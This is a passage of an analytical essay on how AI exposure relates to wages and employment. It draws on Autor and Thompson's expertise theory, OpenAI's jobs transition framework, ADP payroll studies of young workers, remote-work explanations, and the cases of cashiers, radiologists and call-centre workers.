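Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automating a job's easier tasks has the opposite effect on workers from automating its harder ones. They define expertise as the ability to do tasks that require training. The same task can be hard by the standards of one job and easy by those of another.

Suppose an occupation has four tasks, which need 1, 2, 6 and 12 months of training, and automation takes over one of them. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) also use an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to explain the theory.

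| | Easiest task automated | Hardest task automated |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the remaining tasks | 2, 6 and 12 months | 1, 2 and 6 months |
| Average (5.25 months before) | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| Expected pay | Up | Flat or down |
| Expected employment | Flat or down | Up |

If the 12-month task is automated, anyone with six months of training can do the whole job. More people can enter the occupation, and the competition holds down pay. If the one-month task is automated instead, workers spend all their time on harder work that fewer people can do, so their pay rises. Autor and Thompson expect employment to fall in this case because fewer people qualify for the job. They acknowledge that employment could also plausibly fall because each worker produces more, so fewer are needed to meet demand.

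For example, computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem solving, while inventory clerks lost some of their more specialized checks and kept counting, stocking and weighing goods.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
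| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. The number of inventory clerk jobs nearly tripled while pay fell 13 percent.

Other changes, such as the growth of large warehouses, could also have affected these two jobs, so Autor and Thompson's broader test is more convincing. They compared the government's task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They used each task's wording to rate the expertise it required, counting rare and specialized words as a sign of expertise. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise than those on the 1977 list, and the reverse tended to happen where they required less. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell tended to shrink.

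This is a serious problem for premise 4. Both clerical jobs were highly exposed to computers and paid about the same in 1980, so no one could have used exposure or wages to predict which would shrink. The comparison also shows that "job loss" is too narrow a measure of harm. Auer and colleagues treated AI that reaches a job's core skills as a threat to its workers. Autor and Thompson's evidence suggests that such workers may well lose pay while their occupation grows.

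### Demand, and work that still needs a person

Lower costs can also create jobs. Suppose AI saves a share $s$ of the labor needed for each unit of a product, and the price falls by the same share. If each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by $\varepsilon$ percent, then employment changes by the factor

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = (1-s)(1+\varepsilon s)$$

where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of workers before and after. With a labor saving of 20 percent and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, employment falls to 0.8 × 1.1, or 88 percent of its old level. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1.5, it rises to 0.8 × 1.3, or 104 percent. The software and the exposure are the same in both cases.

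*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, combines exposure with this demand response and with "human necessity", meaning how much a job needs a person. A job may need a person because the work is physical, because customers are paying for care or trust, or because somebody has to be accountable. For example, court reporters are near the top of some exposure rankings, but most US jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript.

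An accountability rule can preserve a profession even if some of its members lose their jobs. As Richmond points out, courts may still require lawyers, but fewer lawyers will have work if each can handle many more cases and clients don't bring many more.

The framework sorts 921 occupations into four groups. The table below gives the share of working time that language models could affect, how much of that share people already use ChatGPT for, and the unemployment rate.

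| Group | Share of US jobs | Time exposed | Time exposed and in use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Richmond uses the ChatGPT figures to support the framework, since people use ChatGPT much more in high-risk jobs than in those that should change least. But they use it almost as much in the jobs that should grow, so high use doesn't distinguish workers whom AI might replace from workers for whom it might create demand. Unemployment doesn't distinguish them either, since it rose by 0.3 percentage points in all three exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the least exposed one.

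The judgments added to the exposure scores are more doubtful than the scores themselves. OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models judged which occupations need a person and how demand would respond to a 10 percent price cut. For teachers, the estimated response is between 0.3 and 0.45, against 0.72 in a published study that Richmond cites as broadly consistent. The sorting of occupations can depend heavily on such judgments, as it does for software developers. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) gives them as an example of a job that could grow, while OpenAI's summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), lists them among the jobs that will reorganize.

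OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the technology and benefits if policymakers believe that highly exposed jobs will mostly change or grow rather than vanish. Outsiders can't check the ChatGPT data behind the report. Richmond does state that the categories aren't forecasts and that the demand estimates are rough. Adding demand and accountability to exposure is sound economics whoever proposes it, but the percentages deserve much less weight.

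### Do exposure scores predict unemployment?

In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) tested the scores against records of who received unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020. The records include people's most recent occupation, so the researchers could estimate unemployment risk for broad occupational groups by state and month. The best single score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in risk, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent. The share of workers with a bachelor's degree explained 1.8 percent, so schooling, a common measure of skill level, was also a weak predictor.

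A model that combined all the scores explained 29.1 percent. When Frank and colleagues added the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and date, the share explained rose from 57.9 to 76.2 percent. The scores also improved predictions for data the researchers had held back. The study's title is therefore accurate only for the scores combined.

Even the combination doesn't show that AI caused anyone to lose a job. The records end two years before ChatGPT, and they include 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels. A score that separates desk work from serving customers in person could help predict the resulting layoffs even if AI had nothing to do with them.

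Svanberg and colleagues reran the test with two new measures, the share of vision tasks in an occupation and how close those tasks were to being worth automating. Together these explained 10.9 percent of the variation, slightly more than the best older score. They find this notable because the measures cover only computer vision, and they suggest the approach could explain more if it covered other kinds of automation. But vision tasks make up so little of total pay that automating them could hardly have caused much unemployment in the 2010s, so the measures probably pick up other features of the same occupations.

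*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If so, a comparison that begins at the release could attribute to AI a decline that had other causes.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Much of the debate about AI and job loss concerns people at the start of their careers. The unemployment rate for new US graduates rose from about 4 percent in early 2023 to 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) reports that graduates often blame AI for their trouble finding work and that economists are less sure.

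The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of US workers and compare occupations by their exposure to AI. The November 2025 version reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

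An update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses newer data and a simpler measure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The earlier figure of 16 percent measures something different, so it can't be compared with the 19 percent.

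The same records are evidence against the idea that AI has already caused widespread job loss. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose those jobs, so the change would not have shown up in layoff counts.

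Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude. In occupations where users mostly ask Claude for help, there was no similar fall, and experienced workers' employment tended to grow. We would expect this pattern if automation caused the fall. However, the comparison relies on matching conversations to occupations, and Bick and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that matching.

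### Experience is not the same as skill level

Young people's employment has fallen in software development and grown in less exposed jobs, the opposite of what we would expect if advanced skills protected workers. Rankings of occupations by skill level classify a 23-year-old software developer's work as advanced, just like a 45-year-old's, because both have the same occupation and Job Zone, and often the same kind of degree. The two developers differ in experience within the occupation, which none of these rankings measures.

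Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and courses, than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If so, work experience protects people more than a university education does. But in the November 2025 version of their paper, they found that experience may protect people less in occupations with few college graduates, where the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs extended up to age 40. Protection may therefore depend on both experience and skill level, and be strongest for experienced people in jobs that employ many graduates.

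Accounting for education also weakens the main result. In firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. AI may be hurting young people in graduate jobs because those jobs rely on book learning, or something else may have depressed graduate hiring. The payroll data don't distinguish between these explanations.

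*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists other reasons for caution. The gap is larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed jobs already followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. The paper describes its results as patterns and doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

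### Remote work and other explanations

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so remote employers have a reason to hire experienced workers instead. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones exposed to AI (the rank correlation is 0.77). Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom.

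Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

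Measurement error could in principle produce this result, because when two causes overlap, a statistical model tends to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated the problem and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain the result. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

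But in the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap for young workers only from 18 to 15 points, even with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. The two studies measure different things, since a firm can hire a larger share of senior workers without employing fewer young people in total. The remote-work data also end in 2025, and the ADP gap has continued to widen since then. Remote work is a good reason to distrust any estimate that leaves it out, but it doesn't account for most of the gap in the payroll data.

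Other studies find weaker effects or none, as Rost and Stephany summarize in the introduction to their experiment with German managers. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and young people's employment, but it could be due to chance once they accounted for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause. Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations across 110 economies after ChatGPT appeared, but the fall was no clearer for junior jobs than for senior ones. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports job growth in the occupations common among young US graduates.

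The managers in Germany expect the effect to become clearer, though they could be wrong. Before the experiment began, they said AI would reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger reduction for entry-level workers.

### Cashiers, radiologists and call-center workers

The US had about 3.6 million cashiers in 2019 and a little over 3.1 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects a further decline of about 10 percent by 2034. Cashiers do basic work, as measured by both wages and schooling. The decline therefore fits the common claim's prediction but not its explanation, because neither self-checkout nor online shopping needs AI that has mastered the cashier's tasks.

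The best-known forecast of job loss from AI was about radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he expected AI to do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that US radiology programs were offering a record 1,208 training positions that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

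He was partly right about the images, since AI can now take over a large share of the readings in breast screening. His forecast still failed because reading scans is only part of the job, hospitals still want a doctor to answer for the result, and demand for scans has grown. Radiologists' high pay gives hospitals a strong reason to automate their work, so a change in the rules on accountability could affect radiologists' jobs more than another gain in accuracy.

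Exposure has been a better guide to job loss for call-center workers. Customer service representatives score near the top on measures of AI use, and OpenAI's framework puts them in the high-risk group. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen substantially among representatives aged 22 to 25 but had held steady or grown among more experienced ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the total number of US customer service representatives to fall by about 5 percent between 2024 and 2034.

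A fall of 5 percent in ten years is small for work that AI can do so much of. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly everything a remote customer service representative does, but notes many customers still prefer to speak to a person. The framework's rating of human necessity omits this preference, so it may overstate the risk to these workers.

Employment trends fit the common claim for some jobs but not others. The numbers of cashiers and young customer service representatives have fallen, while radiologists are still in demand, as the claim would predict. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of nursing aides, who need little formal training, had held steady or grown at every age, while the number of young software developers had fallen.
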